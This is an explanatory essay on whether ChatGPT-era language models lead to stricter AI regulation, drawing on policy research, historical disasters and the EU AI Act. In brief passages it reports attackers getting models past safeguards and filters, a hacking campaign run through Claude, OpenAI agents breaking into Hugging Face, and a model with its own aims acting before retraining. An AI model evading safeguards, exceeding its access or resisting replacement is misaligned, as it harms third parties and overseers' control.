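# Will large language models lead to stricter AI regulation, and how much control would stronger AI need?

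## What exactly is being claimed?

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then converse, write, program and act through software. LLMs reached a mass public in late November 2022, when OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, put its chatbot ChatGPT on a free website. Within a few months it reportedly had over 100 million users. An argument about regulation began almost at once and has centered on three claims ever since: that language models will get governments' attention and lead to stricter rules, that much stronger AI will need much stricter control, and that this control will have to be international. People often make these claims together, but evidence about one may be irrelevant to the others.

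### From language models to superintelligence

*Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) describes the idea behind a language model as automating the prediction of the next word in a sequence, which researchers had been working on for decades before ChatGPT. A developer runs text through a neural network, a web of simple computing units with adjustable connections between them. When the network predicts badly, an algorithm slightly changes the strength of the connections (the "weights"), and the process repeats over billions or trillions of examples. The network picks up whatever regularities help it predict, so nobody has to type in the rules of grammar or the capitals of Europe.

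This first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from more than 100 experts. Developers then train the model further by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a computer verifies as correct. A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, and lawmakers often use it as a stand-in for how capable the model is.

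The result is a model, which is not yet a product. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Developers can also turn a model into an agent by giving it a memory, a browser and control of a computer, so that it pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. These distinctions matter to regulators because the same model may be harmless in a chat window and much more dangerous with access to a bank's network. A rule that covers only the model can miss the source of the danger.

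Several other terms overlap with "language model", and writers often use them interchangeably. Generative AI covers systems that produce text, images, sound, video or code, of which language models are the best known. A general-purpose AI model, the term in the EU's AI Act, can do many different tasks and go into many products, unlike a chess program. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by what it can do, with no fixed threshold of size or training compute, and adds that the boundary also shifts with the tools and permissions that people give a system. This is a sensible description but an awkward basis for a statute, because a company needs to know in advance whether the statute applies to it.

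In the debate about regulation, "strong AI" means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Since John Searle introduced the phrase in 1980, philosophers have used it for a different idea, the thesis that a computer running the right program would really have a mind. None of the three claims depends on that thesis. People worry that AI could outdo its makers at tasks like programming or persuasion, and it could do so without any inner life.

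A term closely related to strong AI is "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. The investor Hogarth (2023), in *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, says that it usually refers to a computer system that can generate new scientific knowledge and perform any task that humans can. A few paragraphs later he renames it "God-like AI" and describes a superintelligent computer that transforms the world around it. That is a much more powerful system, since superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. This shift in meaning is common, and it matters because an argument that a superintelligence would need extraordinary control does not automatically apply to a system that is only as good as a competent lawyer. None of these terms names a separate kind of machine. Strong AI might well be a language model with more training and better tools, in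 which case "LLMs" and "stronger AI" would be earlier and later stages of the same technology.

Most calls for strict control are driven by the fear that people will lose the ability to correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Official definitions of this "loss of control" differ in how severe it must be. Bengio and colleagues require that systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) quotes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which describes people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The EU definition is broader because it would plausibly include a model that ignores its operators for a day before they stop it, which the first definition would exclude.

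### Three claims that come apart

Stated separately, the claims are these:

1. LLMs will prompt stricter regulation (the wake-up claim).
2. Stronger AI will need much stricter control than today's models (the strict-control claim).
3. That control must be international (the international claim).

The wake-up claim is a forecast about politics, so events can show whether it is right. The other two claims are about what is needed. Counting new laws can't confirm them, because governments can pass unnecessary rules or fail to pass necessary ones.

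Versions of the wake-up claim appeared within weeks of ChatGPT's release. In February 2023 Thierry Breton, then the EU's industry commissioner, told Reuters, in comments carried by RTÉ, that the chatbot showed why Europe needed "a solid regulatory framework". In April Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members of the European Parliament steering the AI Act, said "It's a wake-up call in Europe", according to Fox News. That month he and eleven other members of the European Parliament (2023) wrote in a public letter that the arrival of powerful AI had "prompted us to pause and reflect on our work". They had meant their bill to cover specific high-risk uses, but now they also wanted rules for general-purpose systems and a world summit.

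The letter is the most telling of these because its twelve signatories said they had changed their minds about what their law should contain. Breton was using ChatGPT to argue for rules that the European Commission had proposed before ChatGPT existed, and he would presumably have wanted them anyway. Rachel Bronson, president of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, made a much broader claim in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation. She said that thousands of scientists, "and society as a whole", had begun to "wake up and demand intervention". She was more careful about governments, which she said were "starting to listen".

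Some specialists doubted that language models were the right focus of concern. Joanna Bryson, who teaches the ethics of technology in Berlin, told the German broadcaster DW in *AI: ChatGPT forces debate over rules* (2023) that the rules she and others had recommended for about a decade "are still enough". In the same report the law professor Lilian Edwards, who did want new laws, worried that chatbots were "sucking up the air in the room" while companies and public bodies kept automating decisions in surveillance and criminal justice. If Edwards is right, concern about language models could leave AI regulation as a whole no stricter, or stricter in the wrong place.

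The computer scientist Stuart Russell put the strict-control claim starkly. Russell (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that his research was about how people can keep power, "forever", over entities that will eventually become more powerful than they are, and that regulation had "a huge role to play" in the answer. The international claim had advocates in the same months, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. He recalled in Communications of the ACM that he had called for a "global, neutral, non-profit" agency that would look for solutions together with governments and companies. This is much milder than an inspectorate with powers over national projects, though both count as international governance. The international claim is that countries acting separately would fail, which is stronger than saying that cooperation would be desirable.

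The wake-up claim could be true even if the other two claims are false. Chatbots could alarm legislators into passing strict laws on privacy, fraud and child safety. If stronger AI then arrived and each country's courts and product regulators could handle it much as they handle other software, no further control would be necessary.

The strict-control claim could also be true by itself. Stronger AI might need inspectors and licences (nobody may train or release a model until a regulator approves it), but language models might not bring them about, because they are useful and make people comfortable. And a national government might manage alone if every developer able to build the dangerous systems worked within its borders.

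The international claim can stand alone if it is read as a claim about whatever control AI turns out to need, although the words "that control" seem to tie it to the claim before it. Rules can need international agreement without being severe. Neighbouring countries have to agree on who uses which radio frequencies, yet few people consider radio licensing severe. Similarly, modest rules could be enough for AI, but only if they applied everywhere, since people can copy a model's weights across a border. If governments failed to respond to AI throughout the period of language models, the international claim would be the only one of the three that could still be true.

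OpenAI publicly drew a similar line in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that superintelligence would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities around the world, with power to audit any project above a certain capability. They suggested that the leading developers might also agree to limit how fast capabilities grow each year, an idea now known as pacing. But they wanted no licences or audits for models below the threshold, and judged the risks of existing systems "commensurate with other Internet technologies". A sceptic will notice that this exempted OpenAI's own products. Still, it is coherent to want strict international control later but not for the language models of 2023, and someone who holds that position can also predict that language models will attract strict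 rules, deserved or not.

Timing connects the claims in practice. If stronger AI needs strict control, somebody has to write the rules before it arrives, and legislatures are slow. Much of the hope behind the phrase "wake-up call" is that weaker models will alarm people early, or that one of them will cause a warning shot, an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger danger plain. It would be bad if the strict-control claim were true and the wake-up claim were false.

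### What would count as stricter?

Whether language models have led to "stricter" regulation depends heavily on what one counts. Four things can change, roughly in order of difficulty:

1. Officials pay attention, in speeches, hearings, letters and summits.
2. Legislators introduce bills.
3. A legislature or regulator passes binding rules, meaning legal duties with penalties.
4. Authorities enforce the rules by fining a company, say, or ordering it to change or withdraw a product.

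Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, did the first two within a week. *I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out* (Lieu, 2023), published on 23 January 2023, opens with a paragraph declaring that "the time to act is now", then says that Lieu did not write it. Three days later he introduced a resolution that ChatGPT had written from a prompt asking for one "generally expressing support for Congress to focus on AI". His office announced it in *REP LIEU INTRODUCES FIRST FEDERAL LEGISLATION EVER WRITTEN BY ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE* (2023). MeriTalk noted that the resolution was nonbinding. It would count in any tally of AI legislation for 2023, but it would not have required companies to change anything even if Congress had passed it.

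Attention and bills are weak evidence that binding rules and enforcement will follow. One legislator can introduce a bill, but passing it takes a majority, and by the time a majority is in sight, the companies that would bear the cost have had good reason to organise against it. Politicians can also get credit for responding just by holding a hearing, even if no law follows. The gap between attention and binding law was already wide when ChatGPT appeared. DW reported in February 2023 that hundreds of institutions had released non-binding guidelines on AI since the mid-2010s, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development listed policy initiatives in over 65 countries. Only a few of those countries, including China, had followed through with hard law.

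Delay weakens the inference further. Reuters' *Regulators dust off rule books to tackle generative AI like ChatGPT* (2023) warned that the EU's new legislation would take several years to reach enforcement, long enough for the public to lose interest or for lobbyists to win exemptions. Attention is still some evidence, because legislators seldom regulate what they have never heard of. If officials had ignored language models entirely, the wake-up claim would have been hard to defend.

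The steps can also come out of order. In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT, and DW reported in April that it would lift the ban if OpenAI met a list of conditions by the end of the month. The EU had no AI law in force then, but the authority could enforce existing data protection law without needing a new bill or rule. A new law can also loosen regulation. A US federal statute that overrides tougher state laws (preemption) is binding, but it may leave companies with fewer duties than before. A change therefore counts as stricter only if it leaves developers or users of AI with heavier legal duties or a greater likelihood of being penalized for breaking them. To support the wake-up claim, it must also be partly due to language models, which can't be assumed of a law such as the EU's AI law, since work on that began in 2018.

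Company promises fail this test, however demanding they sound. Bengio and colleagues found that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Most such measures were voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of them into law. Suppose a company's framework promises to hold back any model that fails a safety evaluation, and a model fails while a rival is about to release its own. The company can rewrite a voluntary framework that week and release the model, but if a statute obliges it to keep to its framework, a regulator can fine it for the release.

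## When does a shock lead to new rules?

Calling a startling event a "wake-up call" implies that people will see a danger they had overlooked and that governments will act on it. Political scientists have studied that sequence for decades, mostly after reactor accidents, oil spills, floods and epidemics. Shocks usually attract attention, but whether they lead to binding rules is much less certain. In one well-studied case, lawmakers responded to shocks by loosening the law.

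### Problems, solutions and politics

The usual starting point is the multiple streams framework, which the American political scientist John Kingdon published in 1984 to explain why a government can ignore a problem for years and then act on it within months. Kingdon thought that problems, solutions and politics mostly develop in separate "streams", and that big changes become possible when the three meet.

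Many bad conditions persist without any official treating them as the government's responsibility. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), a condition may become a policy problem through public feedback on existing programmes, or through a major event that makes people think policymakers could fix it. Analysts and officials develop proposals, often with no crisis in view, and the strongest ones are technically workable and easy to put into practice. Politics changes with elections, lobbying and the public mood. When a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide, a policy window opens, usually briefly. Someone then has to use it. Kingdon's "policy entrepreneurs" have been promoting a proposal, sometimes for years, and now present it as the answer to the newly prominent problem.

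American law on oil spills followed this pattern closely. Congress had been deadlocked since 1975 over who should pay for spills, as Kahn recounts in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?* (2007). On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska and spilled more than 10 million gallons of crude oil. The House of Representatives then passed a liability bill by 375 votes to 5, and the Oil Pollution Act became law in 1990. Supporters had spent most of 15 years working on the idea of making polluters pay, and the spill made it very hard to vote against.

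Kingdon called a crisis that pushes a problem into view a "focusing event". Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, made the idea precise enough to study by limiting it to sudden, relatively rare and harmful events. Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compares the political aftermath of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most such events change which issues dominate a policy field. Some interest groups then try to expand the issue, while others try to contain it. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* (Birkland and Schwaeble, 2019) cautions that focusing events work differently in different fields and at different times. ChatGPT's release fits the definition awkwardly because it was sudden and startling but did no obvious harm.

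### Four shocks and their results

On 28 March 1979 a cooling failure, made worse by operators' mistakes, partly melted a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died, but about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days earlier. In polls that Kahn cites, support for building more nuclear plants fell from 57% a month before the accident to 46% a month after. A presidential commission criticised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which tightened its rules on operator training and emergency planning, and the industry set up its own inspection body. But in November the House rejected a six-month moratorium on new construction permits by 254 votes to 135, although it would have affected eight plants at most.

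Other governments read the American reports and improved their own training, but they didn't negotiate a treaty. No fallout had crossed a border, and the accident had exposed faults in American supervision that Americans could correct themselves. Even the domestic effect is easy to overstate. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) points out that before the accident, safety regulation was already getting stricter and utilities had cancelled many planned reactors.

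Within about five months of the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, governments agreed two binding conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance after them. Two days after the explosion, workers at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant, had detected radiation that had drifted across the Baltic. The Soviet Union admitted the accident only after Sweden pressed it, and gave a full account in late August. Neighbouring countries discovered that no treaty obliged a country to warn them of a nuclear accident. The Soviet Union was already a member of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose staff knew both nuclear engineering and treaty drafting.

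That is very fast for international law, but the conventions were modest. They require governments to report an accident and provide for help afterwards, but they do not regulate how reactors are designed or operated. The Fukushima accident of 2011 had the same top rating on the international severity scale, yet the IAEA's members agreed only to a non-binding action plan. The national responses were far more drastic. AI Impacts records that Japan shut down all of its reactors, later reopening some, and that Germany decided to close its own permanently.

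The treaty to protect the ozone layer followed a scientific discovery, not an accident. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Industry resisted regulation for a decade. Then in 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which has since phased out about 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990.

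Much of the groundwork for ozone regulation was in place before the ozone hole made the news. Countries signed the Vienna Convention, the framework treaty on ozone, in March 1985, two months before the discovery of the hole was published, although AI Impacts counts the treaty among the discovery's results. The UN Environment Programme had been bringing governments together, and its director, Mostafa Tolba, was good at brokering compromises. The chemical company DuPont expected to profit from substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals and dropped its opposition to regulation. The Reagan administration, though generally hostile to regulation, pushed for a strong treaty after Secretary of State George Shultz took up the cause.

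Pandemics have a worse record of leading to new rules. Countries contained SARS within four months in 2003 and revised the International Health Regulations two years later. After Ebola spread through West Africa in 2014, experts called for better coordination, but no new binding agreement followed. COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) decided in December 2021 to write a pandemic treaty, and adopted it in 2025 without the United States. The treaty has no direct enforcement power, and its negotiators had still not settled how countries would share pathogens.

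COVID-19 also led to few new limits on risky laboratory research. Some biosecurity experts had wanted for years to curb gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous to study them. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that even a remote chance of a laboratory leak should have been enough reason to ban the riskiest work. The pandemic may have made a ban harder, because the issue became more politicised. As of August 2025 the research continued "largely unfettered" around the world, although the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it.

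### Five conditions for an agreement

Comparisons of these cases suggest that an international agreement is more likely after a shock if the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, and someone already has a workable solution. An agreement is also more likely if the main countries are willing to negotiate in an existing institution, and if the governments and companies that could block it have reasons to accept it.

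| Shock | Existing institution | Clear cause | Cross-border harm | Political alignment | Available solution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | Only within the US | For US regulation | US reforms, no treaty |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes (UN Environment Programme) | Yes | Yes | Yes, by 1987 | Yes | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes (IAEA) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two conventions in about five months |
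| SARS, 2003, and Ebola, 2014 | Yes (WHO) | Yes | Yes | Partial | Partial | Revised regulations after SARS, no new treaty |
| COVID-19, from 2019 | Yes (WHO) | Disputed | Yes | No | Partial | Treaty in 2025 without direct enforcement |

The amount of harm isn't on the list because the deadliest shock in the table led to a slow and weak treaty, and the most successful treaty followed atmospheric measurements.

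The table doesn't support much more than that. Five conditions that can each be present or absent give 32 possible combinations, and the table has only five rows, so many other lists of conditions would fit the same history. Whoever fills in the cells also knows the outcome of each case. This is a particular problem for "political alignment", which comes close to saying that governments agreed because they were willing to agree. The cases are also famous, some of them because rules followed. A disaster that briefly made the news and changed nothing is much less likely to be included in a comparison.

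Two cases from AI Impacts fit the list badly. Mad cow disease, which was found to affect people in the mid-1990s, came from feeding cattle meat and bone meal. Dolly the sheep, whose existence became public in 1997, was a clone and harmed nobody. Neither had much to do with genetically modified crops. Yet AI Impacts says both contributed to a sharp rise in European opposition to those crops between 1996 and 1999, and to the national bans and de facto EU moratorium that followed. If that is right, the public can blame the wrong technology and still get it regulated. AI Impacts did not study all of its examples in depth, so this evidence is suggestive at best, but it counts against treating a clear cause as a requirement.

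### Evidence from larger samples

A better test starts with the shocks, or with all the votes and laws in a field, and measures what difference the shocks made. Kahn did this for 380 environmental votes in the US House between 1973 and 2002. Fifteen came soon after one of five disasters: Three Mile Island, the toxic waste dump at Love Canal in New York State, the gas leak at Bhopal in India, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez. He compared each representative's votes on those fifteen with the same person's other environmental votes that year. On average, representatives were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the environmentalists' side after a disaster.

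Kahn attributes the negative effect to a change in the bills. Over their careers in the sample, sponsors of ordinary environmental bills sided with environmentalists 57% of the time, while sponsors of post-disaster bills did so 73% of the time. The post-disaster sponsors were probably trying to get more than Congress would normally accept. Once Kahn accounted for the sponsor's record, the negative effect shrank to almost nothing. Even then, there was no sign that disasters made the average representative more likely to side with environmentalists.

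Responses also varied widely around the average. Representatives were 15 points more likely to support the environmentalists' position after Love Canal, but 27 points less likely to after Chernobyl. Love Canal led to Superfund, a clean-up programme that had cost about $30 billion by 2000. Campaign money seems to matter too. After a disaster, representatives who took nothing from corporations became more likely to vote with the environmentalists, while those who depended heavily on corporate money became less likely to. Attention in Congress also faded. Kahn counted 52 mentions of Three Mile Island in the congressional hearings of 1979 and 1980, but only three in those of 1987 and 1988.

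*The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) used more than 20,000 firearm bills from the 50 US states to compare states that had just had a mass shooting with states that hadn't. A shooting raised the number of gun bills introduced in the following year by about 15%, or 2.4 bills in an average state. This is a large response to a type of crime that accounts for 0.13% of gun deaths. But shootings had no significant effect on the number of laws that tightened gun control. In states with Republican-controlled legislatures, a shooting roughly doubled the number of laws that loosened it.

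The people who classified the laws for Luca and colleagues agreed only about half the time, so the finding about direction rests on 37% of the laws. The study also compares states, so it can't detect a nationwide response. And guns divide American parties more sharply than AI has so far. Still, the study shows that counting bills can be misleading, because someone who saw only the 15% increase would have concluded that shootings lead to stricter gun control.

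Outside the United States, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, used data from 85 countries between 2007 and 2015 to test whether those that had suffered more frequent or more severe floods, storms and other natural hazards went on to improve their policies for reducing disaster risk. The relationship was very weak and slightly negative, though 63 of the countries reported progress anyway. Governments graded themselves, which is a weakness of the study, and eight years may be too short for some reforms. Unlike an AI accident, a flood also involves no company to regulate.

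Climate researchers have begun to theorise about the same gap, which Galanis et al. (2026) call the "attention–policy translation failure". In their model, a disaster can raise voters' concern about climate change while using up the money and political attention a government would need to act on it. The model doesn't establish how often this happens.

The wider literature can't settle the matter either. *Unpacking the multidimensional relationship between crisis and policy change* (Capano, Mastroianni and Profeti, 2026) reviewed 86 studies and found an explicit definition of a crisis in only about a third of the cases. Researchers mostly used labels like "window of opportunity" and explained the outcome afterwards from the details of the case. Kingdon's framework makes this easy to do, because a window is easier to identify after a law has passed than before.

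I expect almost any shock involving AI to produce more bills. Whether the resulting laws tighten or loosen regulation will probably depend on who holds power and whose proposals are ready.

### Would people read an AI disaster as a warning?

Researchers who want to halt the development of more powerful AI published a stricter checklist in 2026. They were looking for events that would lead people to restrain AI development itself, so it isn't enough for an event to produce some new law. A successful warning shot would have to be:

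1. likely to happen at all;
2. timely, leaving room to prevent something worse;
3. visceral enough to make an impression;
4. sudden, so that people don't get used to it by degrees;
5. unexpected enough to change minds;
6. attributable to AI in the public's eyes, whether or not AI was really responsible;
7. a cause of backlash against AI development, as opposed to enthusiasm for it;
8. answerable with a policy that already exists and has well-placed advocates.

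An event can do serious damage without provoking a strong public reaction. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security field remember it. The ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in 2021 did no physical damage, but Americans queued for petrol and the White House got involved.

A pandemic that someone created with the help of AI is often the first example people think of. It would clearly be visceral, and probably sudden and unexpected. Its likelihood is harder to judge. AI has made dangerous work on pathogens possible for more people. The safeguards on commercial models are imperfect, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can avoid them altogether. Another worry is that a severe pandemic could occupy governments for years without slowing AI companies much.

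Attributing an outbreak to AI would be very difficult. Scientists still haven't settled where COVID-19 came from, or even where the 1918 influenza began. They would have to show both that a person made the pathogen and that AI made a real difference, and the pathogen itself might contain no trace of either. The best evidence could be in an AI company's records, but the company might prefer to keep quiet. It may also have deleted the conversation, particularly if its filters never flagged it as dangerous. A conversation that got past the safeguards may well have got past the filters too. A careful attacker could spread the work over several accounts and models, or use a model on a private computer that no company monitors.

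Even if investigators overcame all this and proved that AI was involved, the public might still want more AI. During a pandemic, people want vaccines, early detection and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and AI could help with each. *Will there be warning shots?* imagines AI companies blaming the terrorist and asking for freedom to build a better pandemic-defence AI. If the attacker had tricked a model into helping, the companies could add that a more intelligent model would have noticed the trick.

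Something like this has already happened in computer security. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that attackers had used Claude to carry out most of a hacking campaign. It argued that the abilities they had exploited were also crucial for defence. In war, a public that sees machines lost in place of soldiers is also likely to ask for more machines. Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with cutting casualties by up to 30%.

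This argument is sometimes reasonable. If the model that helped the attacker is already on thousands of private computers, stopping the next model from being built won't remove it, and spending on defence may be the most useful thing a government can do. But the argument won't reassure people who mainly fear losing control of AI, since the remedy is a more capable AI. The same pandemic could therefore lead people to support opposite policies, depending on which danger they already had in mind.

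### Should anyone wait for a disaster?

Some people who worry about AI hope that a small disaster will persuade others of the danger. Campaigners for a pause in AI development have criticized this hope as callous, and they also think a disaster wouldn't have that effect. In one of their examples, an AI that controls hospital equipment kills several thousand intensive-care patients. Hospitals would report the deaths separately, one blaming a power failure and another a faulty software update, while lawyers looked for explanations that protected their clients. By the time investigators found the common cause, many people would have settled on a different explanation or lost interest.

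The term "focusing event" suggests the reverse, that an event brings something blurry into focus, as Birkland has noted. The evidence gives the campaigners some support. Capano and colleagues found that the studies they reviewed most often linked ideas in a crisis to policy change through framing, the contest over how to describe a problem. An event is open to anyone's interpretation if people have no framework for understanding it. The campaigners conclude that they must explain the danger in advance, which they would have to do even if no disaster came.

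I think this is right but incomplete, because windows still matter. Someone who expects policy to change in sudden jumps has reason to keep draft bills ready, build relationships with officials before asking them for anything, and avoid risking credibility on fights that can't yet be won, while someone who expects slow persuasion would push more steadily. The oil-spill law needed both years of unsuccessful drafting and a tanker running aground on a reef.

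A more radical objection is that the danger that matters most would come without warning. According to *Will there be warning shots?*, a superintelligence capable of killing everyone wouldn't make a clumsy first attempt that people could stop. Any disaster that humanity survives would probably come from a much weaker system, and people would learn a lesson about weaker systems, such as to keep them away from terrorists. Alarming behaviour in laboratories is easy to dismiss while it is rare and contrived, and people are used to it by the time it becomes competent.

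This depends on AI going from harmless to unstoppable with little in between, and there are two reasons to doubt that it will. Companies often retrain and replace their models, so a model with aims of its own might act before it is ready because it might not get another chance. Current systems are also very uneven, and one that is excellent at programming could badly misjudge its chances of escaping. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in a public failure that fell well short of catastrophe. But none of this guarantees that a clumsy system will fail before the most dangerous one arrives, or that people will draw the right conclusion if it does.

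*Will there be warning shots?* allows that a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence, and cites the Iraq war as a precedent. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unconnected to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. A policy doesn't have to match the event that makes it possible, as long as people in government have it ready.

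Others reply that new rules don't require a disaster. Concern about AI has grown quickly since the start of 2026, and job losses could create pressure for rules even if no system ever escapes control. On this view, comparisons with oil spills and reactor accidents are misleading because politicians could act after those accidents, but an AI disaster might kill them too. Once they understand this, they should treat AI as they would treat a possible war. Supporters of this view point out that governments understood the destructive power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one.

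The nuclear example is weaker than it looks, because fear led governments to take the technology seriously but not to restrain it. Governments that understood the bomb's potential before the first detonation tried to build it. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both professed to want complete nuclear disarmament, but they never agreed on how to do it. The ozone hole is a better precedent for acting before a catastrophe, though by 1987 the measurements were hard to dispute and the main producers could make money from the alternative.

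## Did ChatGPT lead to stricter rules?

ChatGPT startled people without doing obvious harm, so the years after its release are a test of whether a product can lead to regulation without a disaster. Binding rules followed in the EU and China, and for a while in the United States, but it is harder to tell which of them would have been adopted without ChatGPT.

### Opinion before and after the launch

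*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison of views before and after ChatGPT's release. The researchers surveyed 524 elected officials from American townships, municipalities and counties in spring 2022, and asked 504 officials the same questions in May and June 2023. The share who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, though the difference between these increases could be due to chance.

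Because the second sample was new, the survey can't show that any individual official changed their mind. The people who answered in 2023 may already have been more worried. Something similar happened on Twitter. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT from its first two months and found that the mood grew more critical, mainly because sceptics joined the discussion late. Programmers and mathematicians tended to join early and be enthusiastic, while people who write for a living tended to join later and have more doubts. The early enthusiasts mostly kept their opinions.

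A shift of that kind probably doesn't explain much of the survey result. CivicPulse, the non-profit that ran both surveys, drew random samples of officials. The 2023 sample contained slightly more Republicans (59%, up from 55%), which should have lowered support for regulation. The 18-point rise is also about six times the standard error for samples of this size, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The cause of the rise is less certain. GPT-4, several image generators and a well-known open letter calling for a pause in AI development all appeared between the two surveys, and Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other influences.

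The officials' support for specific policies, such as a tax on robots or stronger antitrust law, didn't change significantly. Neither did the effects they expected AI to have by 2050. This may be partly because each official saw only five of the fifteen policy questions, which left roughly 170 answers per policy in each survey, too few to reliably detect a change of less than about ten points. But people can also easily agree that someone should regulate AI without having a particular rule in mind, and 57% of the officials thought their own governments were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years.

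News coverage of AI also surged. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* compared English-language news articles from the six months before and after the launch, and found that attention to AI rose tenfold. Experts and political leaders also became more prominent in the coverage. Swedish politicians were slower to join the debate. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) studied 74 opinion pieces about AI published in Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023. The number of pieces rose sharply from January 2023, and most of the new concern about risk was about near-term problems like biased software. Academics wrote 31 of the pieces and politicians wrote 14, and no politician made long-term risk a central argument.

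Two studies seem to differ on how much EU discussion of AI changed around the arrival of ChatGPT. In *Post-GPT Policy* (2025), Kajava, Öhman and colleagues studied how discussion of risk shifted in EU policy documents and media articles around the arrival of ChatGPT and the AI Act. They found an emphasis on cybersecurity, AI literacy, unequal access to computing power between regions, and harms that occur at scale. But the political scientists Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer found that the European Parliament's narratives about AI hardly changed between 2020 and 2024. According to *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from Goldmann's research institute, CAIS, the Parliament kept describing AI as something governments could manage through coordinated rules.

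These findings are compatible because a narrative is much broader than a list of risks. Members of the Parliament already believed that AI was promising and governable and that Europe should regulate it. ChatGPT fitted those beliefs, so they could add duties for a new kind of model without changing their narrative. American local officials started with less support for regulation, so their support could rise more. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that the important decisions were happening at EU level, which may have left Swedish politicians with less to argue about at home. The evidence that ChatGPT made regulation seem more urgent is much stronger than the evidence that it changed what kind of regulation people wanted.

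### How general-purpose models got into the EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT, and based its rules on how AI is used. Software that screens job applicants would face strict duties, while a spam filter would not. The proposal had no category for a model that could do both jobs. A chatbot would have had to tell people they were talking to a machine, and a non-binding recital said that suppliers of pre-trained models should cooperate with the companies using them. Otherwise, a company that made only the underlying model had almost no duties.

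Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recalls that the Future of Life Institute, where he is head of European policy, and others warned about the gap in a consultation in August 2021. That November, Slovenia suggested that general-purpose AI might need separate treatment. It was then chairing the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws. France developed the idea in 2022, and the Council agreed its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. Under its text, providers of general-purpose systems would have had to meet some of the requirements for high-risk uses, with the details to follow. Governments don't negotiate a text like that in six days, so ChatGPT can't have been the reason for it.

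ChatGPT had much more influence on the European Parliament, which hadn't settled its position yet. In June 2023 the Parliament voted for separate duties for "foundation models", its term for large models that companies can adapt to many purposes. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes this as the first draft to take full account of the new systems.

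The rules for foundation models also became one of the most contested parts of the EU's AI Act. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued that companies should govern foundation models through codes of conduct, without penalties at first. Negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December after a 36-hour session, and the Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. The final text replaces the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model".

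Providers' duties depend on what kind of model they offer, as Uuk explains:

| Duty | Ordinary general-purpose models | Free and open-source models | Models with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
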